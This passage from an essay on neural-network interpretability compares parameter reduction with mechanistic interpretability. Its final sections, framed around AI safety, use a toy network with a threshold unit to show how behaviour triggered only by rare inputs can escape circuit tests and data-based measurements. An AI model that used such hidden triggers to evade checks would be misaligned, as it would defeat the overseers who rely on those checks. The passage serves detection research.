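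Freeborn mainly disputes the claim that sloppiness explains the success of science. Its proponents argue that scientists can find simple models that work because many complex systems depend on only a few parameter combinations. Freeborn considers this a partial explanation at best, because it raises the question of why so many systems are sloppy. Mathematicians can show that models with sufficiently smooth predictions must be sloppy, but that doesn't explain why real systems are so smooth. Similarly, Mao and colleagues traced the low dimension of neural network training to the steeply falling eigenvalues of the data, which leaves open why natural data have this property.

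Freeborn also points out that a reduced model is robust to errors in the sloppy parameters but not to errors in the form of the detailed model. General relativity, for example, started from different assumptions than Newton's law of gravitation rather than adding detail to it. This objection is weaker for neural networks, because the detailed model is the network itself and researchers have all its weights.

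Researchers in both fields agree that compression is important. In *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, Freeborn (2024) argues that scientists can build reduced models only because real systems contain regularities that make them compressible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe explanations as a form of compression, but note that a zip file is shorter than the original without being easier to understand. The same is true of effective parameters written as formulas in unlabelled weights.

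Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, see theory and mechanistic interpretability as complementary, each supporting the other. They expect a "learning mechanics" to emerge, a mathematical theory of how networks train that predicts broad statistical properties and leaves out much of the detail. In their analogy, this theory would be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. Reduction seems closer to the physics. So far, the mixed results from Pythia-1B suggest that the two kinds of measurement can inform but not replace each other. Simon and colleagues also note that the emerging theory favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees, which limits its use for rare failures.

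### Doubts about explaining large networks

The AI Frontiers essay questions whether anyone can give a mechanistic account of a whole large network. Sun and Toneva, who work on mechanistic interpretability, write that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation and often produces interpretations in ad hoc ways. They add that interpreting a network that solves a complex task is at least as hard as designing an algorithm for the task by hand. They also cite evidence that larger Pythia models use more components to carry out the same algorithm.

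Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic interpretability might be unable to succeed if networks often rely on important "alien concepts", which influence their behaviour but which no human could ever understand. The field therefore depends on the assumption that networks do not rely on such concepts often. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this view explanatory optimism, and present it as a conjecture that they do not try to prove. They add that explaining a model may not be enough to explain a product that runs the model repeatedly, gives it tools or combines it with other models.

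Many of these doubts also apply to reduction. If a network's behaviour has no short description, no small set of effective parameters can cover everything it does. An analyst can respond by narrowing the quantities of interest, much as circuit researchers have studied models with billions of parameters by explaining one task at a time.

### Whether a network will behave differently on a rare input

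For AI safety, an important question is whether a network will behave differently on an input that it almost never receives. We can build a simple case by adding one unit to the two-weight network:

$$f(x) = b\,a\,x + v\,\max(0,\ x-1000)$$

Suppose *ab* = 6, *v* = 50 and every input in the data lies between −10 and 10. The extra unit is off for all of these inputs, so the network computes 6*x*. For an input of 1,100, the first term gives 6,600 and the extra unit adds 5,000.

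A reduction based on the ordinary data gives *cx* with *c* = 6. The weight *v* has no effect on those data, so the reduction removes it without causing any error. If the analyst includes inputs above 1,000 in the quantities of interest, the same procedure keeps *v*. The analyst can therefore use reduction to answer the question only for kinds of rare input that they can name and sample.

Reading the weights works better in this example because the threshold of 1,000 is stored in the network's file. A reader can work out that the slope changes from 6 to 56 there without running the network on any large input. Part of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's case for mechanistic explanations is that an account based only on behaviour has to leave out large parts of the input space or describe them coarsely, because there are too many possible inputs to cover one by one.

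The usual test for circuits would still miss the extra unit. Deleting it changes no answers on the ordinary data, so a circuit without it would have zero error. In the XOR network, too, all 85 circuits agree on the tested inputs, but the test doesn't guarantee that they agree on others. The advantage comes from accounting for every weight, which is easy for three weights and a threshold but much harder for a language model. Even the parameter decomposition of a model with 67 million parameters left some of the model's performance unexplained.

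With either approach, confirming a rare behaviour is easier than ruling one out. If a researcher finds a mechanism that seems to respond to an unusual phrase, they can check this by running the network on that phrase. Failing to find such a mechanism is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the search may have missed it. Similarly, a reduced model that matches the original on a million ordinary inputs may still differ from it on other kinds of input.

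Ji and colleagues hope that automatic measurements of every component during training will eventually show researchers when and where a new mechanism forms. For a rare behaviour, the data used for these measurements would have to include some of the inputs that trigger it. In the example above, the extra unit's Fisher entries are exactly zero on the ordinary data, so measurements on that data would not detect it.
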